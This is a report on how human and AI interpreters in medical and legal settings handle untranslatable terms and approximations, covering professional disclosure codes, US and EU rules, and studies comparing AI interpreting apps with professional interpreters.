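# Flagging untranslatable terms and approximations in AI interpreting for medicine and law

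## What does it mean that something cannot be translated exactly?

Interpreting means rendering speech from one language into another during a live exchange. "Translation" means the same work on written text, but is also the general term for both. Hospitals, courts and police forces need interpreters when a patient, defendant or witness does not speak the local language. Some now use AI interpreting, in which a program renders live speech into another language as speech or on-screen text.

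Much of what people say in medical and legal settings has an exact counterpart in the other language. "Take one tablet twice a day" is seldom hard to translate. Where no exact counterpart exists, the interpreter, human or machine, must use an *approximation*, a rendering that conveys only part of the meaning or adds something to it. The listener usually cannot tell. A doctor who knows no Spanish hears an English sentence and assumes it is what the patient said. *Disclosure* means telling the parties, in time for them to act, that a rendering is approximate or that the original was unclear. A *flag* is the signal that tells them, such as a spoken aside, a note on the screen or a highlighted phrase. The interpreter can also make a *clarification request* by asking the speaker, for example, "Do you mean your mother or your aunt?"

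### Three situations that call for disclosure

An *untranslatable term* is a word or phrase for which the other language has no expression with the same full meaning, though an interpreter can still explain it at greater length. NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples* limits the term to concepts for which nothing comparable exists in the other language's society. The document is a companion to the draft practice standards of the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care, a US professional body.

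In medicine, the obvious examples are names for illnesses. Many Spanish speakers from Latin America talk of *nervios*. *Culturally Considerate Trauma-Focused Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment in Latine/x Populations*, a review of therapies, describes this as a complex of physical, emotional and social experiences. It can be a lasting trait or a passing state. An *ataque de nervios* is an acute, intense episode that follows a major stressful event, particularly in the family. No English diagnosis matches these terms exactly. English terms can also lack an equivalent in other languages. A South African informant quoted in *Health care providers’ perceptions of barriers to perinatal mental healthcare* said that Xhosa has no direct translation for depression or anxiety, and that patients often report a headache or a bad back instead.

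Whether a term has an equivalent can depend on who is listening. In *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations*, Brandenberger, Stedman and colleagues (2025) tested Google Translate on a simulated visit by a child with a fever and a respiratory infection. They report that Mandarin and Urdu have no word for "crackles" or "wheezes", the sounds a doctor hears through a stethoscope, and that the app mimicked the noises instead. Mandarin-speaking doctors do have technical terms for these sounds, such as *xiàomíngyīn* for a wheeze, but a parent may never have heard them.

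The legal example is the US plea of "no contest", or *nolo contendere*. As the immigration-law resource Norton Tooby explains, a defendant who enters this plea does not expressly admit guilt, but waives the right to a trial and lets the court treat him as if he were guilty. Many legal systems have no such plea, and in some of them defendants do not enter pleas at all. Translating it as "guilty" overstates what the defendant admits. "I do not dispute the charge" is closer but leaves out the consequences, which can be severe for the people who need interpreters. Under US immigration law, a no contest plea followed by any limit on the defendant's freedom counts as a conviction.

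In other cases, both languages have words for the same subject but divide it differently. One word in the source language may cover several meanings that the other language separates, so a speaker of the other language has to pick one. Blocker, Hallford and colleagues (2020), in *Eliciting culturally and medically informative family health histories from Marshallese patients*, interviewed six Marshallese adults in the United States about how they refer to relatives. One calls her aunts *mama*, the word for mother; another said that even fourth cousins mostly refer to each other as brothers and sisters. An interpreter working into English has to say "mother" or "aunt", and a genetic counsellor tracing an inherited disease will draw a different family tree depending on which word the interpreter chooses.

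The English verb "drop" covers both accidents and deliberate acts, but Spanish speakers habitually use different constructions for the two. In a US interrogation quoted in NMTIA's *Language and Culture as Sources of Inequality in US Police Interrogations* (2026), slides from an association of translators and interpreters, an officer asked a suspect whether he had dropped a woman or she had fallen. The interpreter asked in Spanish whether he had *thrown* her. The slides also note that "Mary missed her flight" has two Turkish versions, with different verb endings, one for a speaker who saw it happen and one for a speaker who heard or inferred it. The English sentence doesn't show the interpreter which to use, and a court would want to know whether a witness saw the event.

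Most ambiguity is harmless because context settles it. For example, "bank" has two meanings, but it doesn't need a flag in a sentence about a loan. Ambiguity matters when context leaves the meaning open and something depends on which meaning is intended.

The remaining situation comes less from the two languages than from the interpreter's uncertainty about what the speaker said or how to render it. A doctor may name an unfamiliar drug. In court, a witness may mumble, the video link may be poor, or two lawyers may talk at once, all of which California Courts' *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2025) lists as common impediments. Human interpreters do not always admit when they are unsure. In *Interpreters' experiences of participating in an introduction course in the healthcare sector*, an observational study of interpreters working with Danish, some participants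 found "osteoarthritis" hard to put into Arabic, and a Russian interpreter had trouble with "a crick in one's neck". Some guessed at such terms because they feared complaints or losing the job. When one interpreter asked a doctor what a word meant, the doctor asked how long the interpreter had been in the trade. Software also guesses, and in the French test by Brandenberger and colleagues, the app registered the English words "little one" as "Italy won".

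Professional codes call for a human interpreter to speak up in all three situations, but each needs a different remedy. If the interpreter did not catch a word, the speaker can repeat it. With *mama*, somebody has to ask which woman the patient means, because repeating the word will not help. With *nervios*, the doctor needs an explanation, and neither repetition nor a choice between two meanings is enough. If a flag reads only "this translation may be inaccurate", the listener has to work out which of these to try.

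### A classification of mismatches

*Translating the Untranslatable* (Bremerman, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most systematic account so far of where translation gaps come from. It sorts them into three domains and thirteen types.

| Domain | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Novel words | Spanish *sobremesa*, the time people spend talking at the table after a meal |
| | Specificity | Chinese has several words for "uncle", depending on the relationship |
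| | Syntax | Chinese speakers can put the object first for emphasis |
| | Verb forms | Japanese verbs mark formality; the Spanish subjunctive marks hypotheticals and opinions |
| | Other inflections | Spanish *profesor* and *profesora*, a male and a female teacher |
| Figurative | Phonetics | "Peter Piper picked a peck" |
| | Orthography | The Japanese character for "grass" means "lol", because "wwww" looks like grass |
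| | Pun | "Is your refrigerator running?" |
| | Idiom | "To shoot yourself in the foot" |
| | Slang | "He's got rizz" |
| Cultural | Religion | "Who will be the sacrificial lamb?" |
| | History | "Let's have a tea party in Boston" |
| | Customs | A building with no thirteenth floor |

To build a dataset from the scheme, the team had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write 100 Spanish and 100 Japanese sentences of each type and translate them into English in several ways. Language experts checked a tenth of the sentences and accepted about 95% of those as genuine examples. They rejected *estribillo*, for instance, because it has an ordinary English equivalent, the "chorus" of a song.

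The scheme is useful for medicine and law, but it needs some adjusting. Tongue-twisters and puns rarely decide a diagnosis, but specificity (as with *mama*) and verb forms (as with the Turkish endings) can. The boundaries between types are also loose. The paper uses *sobremesa* as an example of a novel word in one part and of a custom in another, and *ataque de nervios* could go under either heading. The scheme also has no type for cases where the interpreter did not hear properly, because it classifies sentences whose wording is already certain.

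The more important proposal concerns what a translation system should do about a mismatch. A standard system produces its output piece by piece, and the probability of a translation *e* for a source sentence *f* is

$$P(e \mid f) = \prod_i P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, f)$$

where each *t* is a word or part of a word. The system scores each piece in the light of the source and of the pieces before it, and nothing in the formula represents the possibility that no *e* is fully right. Bremerman and colleagues would split the task in three:

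$$P(u \mid f) \cdot P(c \mid f, u, m) \cdot P(e \mid f, u, m, c)$$

Here *u* is the type of mismatch, *m* the setting, and *c* the strategy for handling the mismatch. The system would first identify the problem, then choose a strategy that suits the problem and the setting, and only then write the sentence. Strictly, the product is the joint probability of one type, one strategy and one sentence. Summing over all types and strategies would give the probability of the sentence alone. The team presents this as a way of thinking and has not built it. In this scheme, the decision to disclose would be part of choosing *c*.

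### Six ways to render one clinical term

The list of six strategies below is adapted from earlier translation research. Suppose a patient tells a psychiatrist, "Me dio un ataque de nervios cuando murió mi hermano." The last four words mean "when my brother died". An interpreter could handle the rest in any of these ways.

| Strategy | What the interpreter does | Possible English |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Substitutes something with a similar role in the listener's culture | "I had a panic attack when my brother died." |
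| Annotation | Adds an explanation | "I had an *ataque de nervios* when my brother died. That is an acute, intense episode after a major stress, often in the family." |
| Borrowing | Keeps the original term | "I had an *ataque de nervios* when my brother died." |
| Calque | Translates the parts literally | "I had an attack of nerves when my brother died." |
| Options | Offers several renderings | "I had a panic attack, or a breakdown, when my brother died." |
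| Paraphrase | Restates the sense in plain words | "I suddenly became terribly distressed when my brother died." |

These differ in accuracy, and even more in what they let the psychiatrist notice. With annotation, borrowing or options, the psychiatrist can hear that a term had no exact equivalent and ask about it. Borrowing does no more than that, which may be enough if the patient is there to explain. Adaptation is the riskiest in a clinic, because "panic attack" is a psychiatric term with its own criteria, and it may well end up in the notes as the patient's own complaint even though the patient never used it. "Attack of nerves" sounds like stage fright. The paraphrase is fair but incomplete, because it hides the fact that the patient used the name of a recognised condition.

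Annotation slows live speech, because someone has to say the note aloud while everybody waits. Even so, bilingual raters in the team's own study liked it best on average, though they were judging written sentences. Working interpreters have no settled way of handling such terms. In *Evaluation of a Genetics Education Program for Health Interpreters*, a pilot study, their answers about whether to keep the English word or choose an equivalent fell into two clusters, which suggests that the same genetic term may reach two patients in quite different forms. GPT-4o, given no instruction about strategy, translated *sobremesa* as "after-dinner conversation", which is a good translation but doesn't show an English reader that the Spanish had a special word.

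### Why an approximation is not an error

An error is a rendering that a competent interpreter with the same information would replace with a better one. An approximation may be the best rendering available, but it can still mislead if nobody mentions that its meaning differs from the original.

The clearest case comes from *From the Crime Scene to the Language Lab and Back* (2022), in which the linguist Luna Filipović examines transcripts of a Californian homicide investigation. A suspect who spoke only Spanish was describing how he had carried the victim down some stairs. He said *se me cayó*, roughly "she fell on me", the construction Spanish speakers use for accidents. The interpreter at the scene, a relative of his, said in English that he had dropped her on the stairs. Filipović judges this technically not incorrect, since English speakers also say "I dropped her" of accidents. But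 the officer apparently took it to mean that he had done it on purpose, and none of the officers and interpreters who questioned him later showed any sign of knowing that he had denied intent. His intent made the difference between manslaughter and murder, in a state that has the death penalty. The data are anonymous, so the outcome is unknown.

The interpreter could have said "I dropped her by accident", so this was arguably a plain error. However, the suspect did not use separate words for "by accident", and legal interpreters have instructions not to add words. Filipović suggests that the interpreter add the phrase anyway and disclose this by explaining to everyone what was added and why.

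The same interrogation contains a clear error. According to the transcript in BBC Science Focus' *Translation errors in police interviews could send innocent people to jail*, the officer next asked where he had dropped her, and the interpreter asked him in Spanish where he had *thrown* her. The suspect had just used a verb that described an accident, so a better translation was available. He answered, "Here." In two steps, his account of an accident had become something close to an admission. Filipović (2021), in *Confession to Make*, calls such episodes inadvertent confessions and lists the difficulty of exact translation among their causes, along with poor command of the language and pressure from the questioner.

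The distinction matters to anyone checking an interpreter's work, because errors are usually dealt with by finding and correcting them. A reviewer who compared "I dropped her" with the Spanish might well accept it, and might also accept some of the software's output. Brandenberger and colleagues found that Urdu has no commonly used term for "vagina", and that Google Translate produced a poetic phrase meaning the channel where the menstrual blood flows. The phrase is not false, but many parents would hardly understand it, and the English-speaking doctor would have no reason to suspect a problem.

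### How AI interpreting works

Many AI interpreting systems run three programs in sequence. A speech recogniser turns speech into text, a translation model translates the text, and a speech synthesiser reads the translation aloud. The version of Google Translate that Brandenberger and colleagues tested in 2023 showed both texts on the phone, so speakers could spot a recognition error in their own language and try again. In the simplest form of this design, each program passes on only its highest-scoring result. Even if the recogniser scored "little one" and "Italy won" almost equally, the translation model would receive only the higher-scoring phrase, with no sign that the other was nearly as likely. Translation errors do not appear in the speaker's own text. A French sentence meaning that a child was badly congested appeared correctly on the screen but came out in English as "he is really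 pissed off". Other systems use a single model to convert speech in one language directly into speech or text in the other. Such a model can use tone and emphasis, which a transcript leaves out, but if it shows no transcript, speakers cannot check whether it recognised their words correctly. Neither design normally includes a step that identifies a mismatch and determines whether to mention it. Unless a developer adds one through training or instructions, the system usually produces a fluent sentence with no flag.

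## What must human interpreters disclose, and does any rule ask the same of AI?

Software can turn an approximation into a fluent sentence without flagging it, which professional interpreters may not do. Their codes require them to say when a term has no equivalent, when they did not understand, and when they find they have made a mistake. Hospital interpreters step in on their own judgement, while court interpreters must get the judge's permission before explaining a word.

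### The duty in health care

NCIHC's 2004 code of ethics and its *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005) set the norm for US health interpreters. The code gives principles, and the 32 standards describe how interpreters put them into practice. NCIHC first consulted 632 interpreters and 141 other people on a draft, and almost every standard was approved by more than 90% of them. It intends hospitals to use the standards in training, hiring and monitoring.

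Several standards cover disclosure. Interpreters who have left out an important word must correct the mistake as soon as possible. If they meet an unfamiliar technical term, they ask for an explanation before going on. If a doctor tells a patient who is fasting for religious reasons to swallow a pill, the interpreter may point out the conflict. Whenever interpreters do anything beyond direct interpreting, they must tell everyone present, with words such as "I, the interpreter, did not understand". NCIHC calls this transparency. Without it, a doctor might mistake the interpreter's question for the patient's, or wonder what the interpreter and patient are discussing.

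The 2005 standards are weaker on untranslatable terms. Interpreters may replace a doctor's technical term with a simpler explanation only if the patient's language has no equivalent, and this standard does not require them to tell the doctor when they do. The transparency standard could be read to require it if an explanation counts as more than direct interpreting, but interpreters could reasonably disagree about whether it does.

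NCIHC is revising both documents, and the draft is much more explicit. Under the draft, interpreters who hear an "untranslatable" word ask the speaker to explain it and let the speaker and listener work out the meaning between them. If a patient says *ataque de nervios*, for example, the interpreter would notice that no English term fits and that the psychiatrist is likely to miss something. The interpreter would tell both people, in both languages, that the next question is the interpreter's own, and ask the patient to describe what happened to her. The interpreter would then render her answer, and the psychiatrist could ask more. When a doctor uses a medical term that the patient's language lacks, the interpreter asks the doctor to describe it.

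The draft leaves the explaining to the speaker because patients have what NCIHC calls communicative autonomy, the right to express themselves in their own words. A stock explanation of *ataque de nervios* may also fit most patients who use the term but be wrong for a particular one. The annotation that bilingual raters liked best in the study by Bremerman and colleagues makes sense for a written text whose author is unavailable. In a clinic it would be a second choice, because the patient can explain what she means.

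Three other parts of the draft matter here.

- **Ambiguity.** Interpreters make a clarification request when a phrase could mean different things in context. In NCIHC's example, a doctor tells the family of a dying patient that the plan is "comfort measures only". This could mean an end to curative treatment, a move to hospice care or a focus on pain relief. The interpreter asks which before saying anything to the family.
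- **Technique.** Interpreters who use a metaphor or build up an explanation in steps consider whether to tell the parties so. They do not have to announce it every time.
- **Errors.** Interpreters keep checking earlier choices against what they learn later, and correct mistakes that affect the meaning or the purpose of the visit. Someone who rendered *mama* as "mother", and hears ten minutes later that the woman was an aunt, has to go back and say so.

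NCIHC deliberately uses "consider whether" often in the draft. Its *Introduction to the Revised Code* describes a move from strict rules to judging each action by its likely results. Under the 2005 standards, interpreters were to correct a mistake "as soon as possible", while under the draft they weigh how serious it is and whether this is the moment to raise it. Good interpreters probably already work this way, since correcting a mistake while someone is receiving bad news can do harm. But the draft contains no list of passages that always need a flag, so anyone who wants to hold software to the same standard will have to write one.

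NCIHC had not adopted the revision as of July 2026, so the clearest statement of what an American health interpreter should do with an untranslatable word is still a proposal. NCIHC began gathering opinions in 2024. Its website still titled the text *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)* and said that readers' comments would help shape the final version. Its *Publication Catalog* still listed the July 2004 code.

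### The duty in court

US court interpreters start from a stricter rule. The *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary*, which Alaska's courts publish, requires them to interpret everything without changing, omitting or adding anything, and "without explanation". When a term has no direct equivalent, or only the interpreter can clear up a misunderstanding, the code has the interpreter ask the court for permission to explain. The Supreme Court of Nevada's *Code of Professional Responsibility* repeats most of this word for word.

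The Iowa Judicial Branch's *Code of Professional Conduct for Court Interpreters and Translators* (2017) gives the fullest version of the procedure in its commentary on Canon 1, the first rule. The interpreter asks the judge's permission to explain the situation, explains it, and then gives the most accurate rendering possible. If no judge is present, as at a deposition (sworn testimony taken before trial), the interpreter informs the lawyers, or whoever is in charge if there are no lawyers.

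Suppose the suspect in Filipović's homicide case had said *se me cayó* on the witness stand. An Iowa interpreter could ask to address the court, explain that Spanish speakers normally use this construction for accidents, and then say "I dropped her". The judge and both lawyers would hear the explanation together, and either lawyer could then dispute it or ask the witness what he meant. Filipović's own proposal, in which the interpreter adds "by accident" and tells everyone, would have a similar result, but the interpreter would have changed the testimony before anybody could object.

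Iowa's code also requires interpreters to preserve a speaker's ambiguities. This is easy when English is ambiguous in the same way as the original, but impossible with *mama*, where the honest course is to raise the problem with the judge. Interpreters may also speak up to have something repeated, to get help with a word they cannot understand or express, or to correct their own errors, but they must make clear that they are speaking for themselves.

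Courts restrict interpreters' explanations more than clinics do because the English version goes into the record, and the judge or jury decides the case on it. An interpreter who adds a helpful phrase has in effect given evidence. A courtroom also has two opposing sides, and almost any comment on a disputed word will help one of them.

Court and hospital interpreting also have different aims. The Model Code is meant to let people who do not speak English understand as much as an English speaker of similar education and intelligence would, but no more. A defendant baffled by "nolo contendere" has to ask his lawyer, whether he speaks English or Spanish. Iowa's interpreters keep to the speaker's level of language even if the listener cannot fully follow it. Under NCIHC's draft, by contrast, a hospital interpreter who notices that someone looks confused should address it. Court interpreters also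 may not give legal advice or explain what a form is for, and explaining what a no contest plea does comes close to legal advice.

Court interpreters must be as unobtrusive as possible, which conflicts with their duty to interrupt a judge whenever a term cannot be translated into English. The drafters evidently expected some reluctance, since they wrote that interpreters should feel "no compunction" about admitting that they cannot cope with a witness or a subject. They did not say what an interpreter should do if the judge refuses to hear the explanation.

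The court codes also have a gap for police interviews, where it may matter most. Iowa's definition of a legal proceeding lists hearings, depositions, settlement talks and preparation with a lawyer, but not police interviews. In Filipović's case, the interpreter at the scene was a relative of the suspect and had presumably never read an interpreting code.

According to the American Translators Association's *Code of Ethics and Professional Practice Commentary*, which also covers interpreters, a written translation should not give a "long-winded explanation" of a judicial procedure that does not exist in the other country, but the translator may not leave the procedure out either. The translator should choose a term that suits the document's purpose, and sometimes the best solution is a footnote or a note to the client. A footnote works well for disclosure because it keeps the comment visibly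 separate from the text. Speech has no footnotes, which is one reason codes for interpreters put so much weight on the interpreter saying "this is the interpreter speaking".

The Australian state of New South Wales has a rule that comes closer to a general duty to disclose approximations. Under the interpreters' code of conduct in its civil procedure rules, interpreters who think a rendering is or could be inaccurate or incomplete, or needs qualification, must say so immediately and provide the correction or explanation. The code expressly covers cases where the original was ambiguous or unclear. If the witness is giving evidence or has already given it, the interpreter must inform the court, and does not need permission to do so. The interpreter's own doubt is enough to trigger this duty, whereas the American codes require a term with no equivalent or an error already discovered.

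### How often do interpreters comply?

Nobody seems to have measured this directly. Researchers have counted interpreters' errors, but those counts are not a substitute, because an interpreter can make an error without knowing it or leave a good approximation unexplained.

The best-known counts of interpreting errors come from *Errors in Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences in Pediatric Encounters* (2003), by the paediatrician Glenn Flores and colleagues. They recorded 13 visits to a children's clinic with Spanish interpreters and found 396 errors, about 30 per visit. They judged that 63% of the errors could have affected the child's care. In one error, the interpreter told a mother to put hydrocortisone cream on the child's whole body, when the doctor had meant only a rash on the face. Some of the interpreters were hospital professionals, and others were whoever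 was around, including nurses, social workers and an 11-year-old sibling.

About half of the errors were omissions. The type most relevant to disclosure is "false fluency", the use of a wrong word or one that does not exist in the language, which is how a guess usually appears on a transcript. It made up 16% of errors, or roughly five per visit. Asking for clarification would have prevented many of these, but not those made by interpreters who believed they had the right word.

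Training makes a large difference. In a later study of 57 emergency visits in Massachusetts (2012), Flores and colleagues found that 12% of the errors made with professional interpreters could have had clinical consequences, compared with 22% of those made with untrained interpreters. Among professionals with at least 100 hours of training, the figure was 2%. The researchers did not test whether these interpreters made fewer serious errors because they asked more questions or because they knew more words.

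There is less direct evidence on whether interpreters disclose problems, and it comes mostly from interviews and single cases, such as the interpreters working with Danish who guessed at terms, and the Californian homicide case. It shows that people who have a duty to disclose, or ought to have one, sometimes fail to do so, but not how often. Anyone who says a human interpreter would have flagged what software missed is therefore assuming something that nobody has established. They are also assuming that the interpreter would be a professional, when the alternative to software is often a bilingual nurse or a relative.

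### What the rules require of AI

A rule about AI translation could require that a qualified person review the output, that users know AI is in use, or that the system disclose specific approximations when it makes them. Only the third requirement resembles human interpreters' duty to disclose.

The most important binding rule in the United States comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. That covers most hospitals. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, in the version in force in July 2026, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

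- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language"

The rule comes closest to addressing approximation where it requires human review of "non-literal" text. It does not require anyone to tell patients that a machine produced the text, nor does it require the machine or the reviewer to mark phrases that have no exact equivalent.

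It is also unclear how far this applies to speech. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* describes machine translation as "text-based", sometimes with audio input or output. A system that runs speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis in sequence fits that description fairly well, but a model that converts speech directly into speech may not. Under a separate requirement for live conversation, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter free of charge, but patients may decline. If they do, and the doctor uses a translation app instead, the rule does not require anyone to warn them about what the app cannot do.

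The same section covers relatives in far more detail than apps. A patient who wants a family member to interpret must ask in private, with a qualified interpreter present, and the hospital must document the request. If an untrained adult interprets during an emergency, the qualified interpreter who arrives later must confirm or supplement what the two sides told each other. No similar rules exist for software, although there are requirements about blurry pictures and lag in video interpreting.

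A commentary on the legal site Mondaq, *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*, concludes that the framework for qualified interpreters neither clearly includes nor excludes AI. *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026), a study for the California Health Care Foundation, is firmer. It reports that neither federal nor Californian rules recognise AI as a substitute for a qualified medical interpreter, and that the US health department has ruled out replacing interpreters with AI in clinical, legal and consent-related conversations, though not for administrative tasks. The civil rights lawyer Deeana Jang told Haynes that the rules plainly require a human in the loop but do not define a "critical" conversation, so each hospital decides for itself which conversations count.

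Federal policy beyond health care has moved the other way. In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language and revoked an order from 2000 that had required agencies to plan for people with limited English. The Justice Department then withdrew its main guidance for organisations that receive federal money, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). In July 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi encouraged agencies to save money through "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation". She wanted any translations to be accurate and to carry a clear note that the English version is authoritative. That note discloses which version prevails in a dispute, but not whether a machine wrote the translation or where it might be wrong.

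None of this repealed the underlying statutes. Hospitals and state courts that take federal money must still obey Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by national origin. But the Justice Department now applies Title VI only to intentional discrimination, and since a 2001 Supreme Court decision individuals cannot sue over practices that are discriminatory only in effect. A hospital that relies on a poor translation app to save money probably does not intend to discriminate.

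State courts have advice rather than rules. In *Machine Translation*, a guide from the National Center for State Courts, Spulak (2025) recommends keeping AI out of the courtroom. Elsewhere, staff might use it for simple matters such as directions to the bathroom, though perhaps not to a particular courtroom, since someone who goes to the wrong one could miss a hearing. Professional legal translators should review any translated document. Spulak also recommends telling people that a machine produced the translation, that it may contain mistakes, and that they can ask for a human. Staff should get informed consent before using AI for a conversation in person. Courts should also have a complaints procedure and keep a record of the system's inputs and outputs. California's experiment with a translation app, covered in the section on courts and policing, falls within the area that Spulak treats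 with most caution.

The guide came out about two months before Bondi's memorandum, which announced that the Justice Department would rescind all its earlier guidance on language access. That includes the 2011 advice Spulak cites, which strongly discouraged machine translation even with a disclaimer. Spulak's recommendations also rest on due process and Title VI, so they still have a legal basis without that advice.

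Spulak also summarises the June 2024 guidance of the SAFE-AI Task Force, a group that writes guidelines for AI in interpreting. It recommends that users be able to accept or refuse AI, switch to a human at any time, control the storage of their data and report errors. They should also receive plain explanations of confidentiality and of how far AI is involved. The option to switch to a human would protect users if they could tell when to use it, but a patient who hears a fluent, wrong sentence has no reason to switch.

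The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, an independent federal agency with only advisory powers, published its report in May 2026. The Commission accepts that AI has become more accurate and cheaper, and recommends "quality-assurance systems such as human reviewers". The errors it lists include adding content that was not in the original. It does not recommend notifying users, although its own survey suggests that such notice is rare. Its researchers examined the websites of 80 counties and found that about 38 offered machine translation, but only six carried any disclaimer about accuracy.

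The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a broader notice requirement. Under Article 50, which the Act as passed made applicable from August 2026, companies whose AI systems interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. It is debatable whether an interpreting app interacts with its users or only carries what they say to each other. The Act's stricter duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which must allow human oversight and come with instructions that state their accuracy and known limits. Those instructions go to the hospital or court that runs the system, not to the patient. The list of high-risk uses includes some in policing, asylum and the courts, but does not name interpreting. The preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work that may fall outside the high-risk category.

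| Rule or guidance | Force | Human review | Notice that AI is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health rule, Code of Federal Regulations | Binding | Yes, for critical, complex or accuracy-dependent text | No |
| Attorney General's memorandum, 2025 | Federal policy | Calls for accuracy only | No, only a note that English is authoritative |
| Spulak, for state courts | Advice | Yes, for documents; no AI in the courtroom | Yes, with consent for use in person |
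| SAFE-AI Task Force, as Spulak summarises it | Advice | A human must be available | Yes, including how far AI is involved |
| U.S. Commission on Civil Rights | Advice | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Oversight, for high-risk systems only | Yes, unless obvious |

None of the six requires a system to disclose a particular approximation.

### Can review or notice do the same job?

For written text, human reviewers can do most of the flagging. Haynes reports that interpreters at Children's Hospital Los Angeles used to spend up to two hours translating each patient's discharge papers, and now correct an AI draft in 5 to 10 minutes. In its own evaluation, which used the interpreters' feedback, the software company rated more than 99% of the Spanish summaries medically acceptable. Reviewers who find an untranslatable term have a professional duty to address it, whatever the software does, and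 the American Translators Association advises replacing it, explaining it or adding a note.

Haynes points out that live speech leaves no time for this. A reviewer who listened to every sentence and stopped the conversation when something was wrong would be doing an interpreter's job. Companies have looked for a compromise. Opalite Health, a start-up whose customers already use its system for clinical conversations, sorts content by risk and sends anything above routine reminders and educational material to a human. That is sensible, but the risk level doesn't show whether the words have exact equivalents in the other language. A routine question about family history can be badly misinterpreted because of the word *mama*, and a frightening talk about surgery may contain no words that are hard to translate.

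Notices have a different weakness, since they stay the same however good or bad the translation is. California's model disclaimer for court websites warns readers that Google Translate can make mistakes and advises them to check with the court or a lawyer. The same warning appears on a correct page and a disastrous one, so it can help people decide whether to trust the system at all, but not which sentence to ask about. Someone who has agreed to AI interpreting and then clicks past the same warning every day is in much the same position as someone who never saw it.

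The interpreters' duty might reach software by one route, the US health rule, which requires a qualified interpreter to follow "generally accepted interpreter ethics principles". The rule names only confidentiality, but NCIHC's standards have included transparency and the correction of errors since 2005, and it would be hard to argue that these are not generally accepted. If regulators let an AI system count as a qualified interpreter, they would have to decide whether it must also announce its uncertainty, ask speakers what they meant, and correct its earlier errors. They would also need a way to penalize violations. Nevada, for example, can remove an interpreter who breaks its code from the court's list. Until regulators take this up, a hospital that wants its AI system to flag approximations has to write that requirement into the contract.

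## What goes wrong when AI interprets in medical care?

Some hospitals are already trying AI interpreting on patients. Lagonsin's *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (2026) describes a test of a live system in ten languages, on wards as well as in clinics, at an Australian network where 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home. Plenty of research covers how often such software makes mistakes, but much less covers what kind of mistakes they are, and almost none covers whether the software flagged them.

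### Google Translate and LingualAI

Two studies from the spring of 2026 compared AI with professional interpreters and reached nearly opposite results. *There's not an APP for That* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) used 14 passages of doctors' speech from recordings of real outpatient visits. A researcher read them aloud to Google Translate, and both the app and qualified medical interpreters rendered them into six languages. Professional translators who had not seen the originals then translated the results back into English (*back-translation*). Reviewers compared each back-translation with the original, and a clinician who did not know which renderings came from the app decided whether the differences mattered medically. They did in 28 of the app's 84 renderings (33.3%) and in 4 of the interpreters' 84 (4.8%).

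Those totals combine very different languages:

| Language | Clinically wrong, Google Translate (of 14) | Clinically wrong, interpreters (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |

With only 14 passages, two errors are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 2% to 43%. In Amharic, the app and the interpreters did about equally well, but when language errors were counted regardless of medical importance, the interpreters did worse, with 9 faulty passages to the app's 6.

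The published statistics also contain what looks like a slip. To compare two methods on the same passages, Feinberg and colleagues used McNemar's test:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Here *b* is the number of passages that only the app got wrong, and *c* is the number that only the interpreters got wrong. The paper gives a value of 45.07 for clinical errors and an odds ratio of 14. Those figures follow from *b* = 56 and *c* = 4, but 56 is the number of passages the app got right. With the correct counts, the value must lie between 18 and 24, depending on how many passages both got wrong. That is still far too large to attribute to chance, so the main finding holds. The difference in purely linguistic errors, 28 against 17, is less certain and might not pass the test.

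Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LingualAI*, tested an app that their own institution, the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston, had built for clinical use. Native speakers acted out three scripted ear, nose and throat visits, 33 lines in all. The app and two certified interpreters each put the clinician's lines into Spanish and the patient's into English. Nine bilingual clinicians then scored the recordings from 1 to 5 on twelve qualities. They weren't told which recordings came from the app, but they could probably tell from its synthetic voice.

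The trial tested whether the app was *non-inferior* to the interpreters, meaning worse by no more than 0.30 points, a margin the team set beforehand. The whole range of statistical uncertainty had to fall within that margin. The app passed on three of the twelve qualities, including meaning and terminology, which matter most for safety.

| Quality | Interpreters | LingualAI | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
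| Terminology | 4.81 | 4.75 | Yes |
| Meaning | 4.82 | 4.70 | Yes |
| Completeness | 4.87 | 4.73 | Yes |
| Cultural appropriateness | 4.89 | 4.49 | No |
| Clarity | 4.88 | 4.36 | No |
| Fluency | 4.86 | 3.72 | No |
| Confidence in using it with patients | 4.82 | 4.22 | No |

Only terminology passed with a stricter margin of 0.20. The raters also agreed poorly with each other (0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and only four were still taking part by the third visit.

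Average scores can hide rare but serious errors. If a system matched the interpreters on 13 of every 14 lines but scored 1 on the other, where they scored 5, its average would still be within 0.30 of theirs. That probably did not happen here, because Singh and colleagues found that most of the errors concerned delivery, such as misplaced pauses and a flat voice. But a hospital that saw only the averages couldn't rule it out.

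### Why the results differ

Language explains a good part of the difference between the two studies. Singh and colleagues tested only Spanish, a language in which Google Translate also did fairly well. Most of the app's clinical errors in the other study came from Arabic, Swahili and Burmese.

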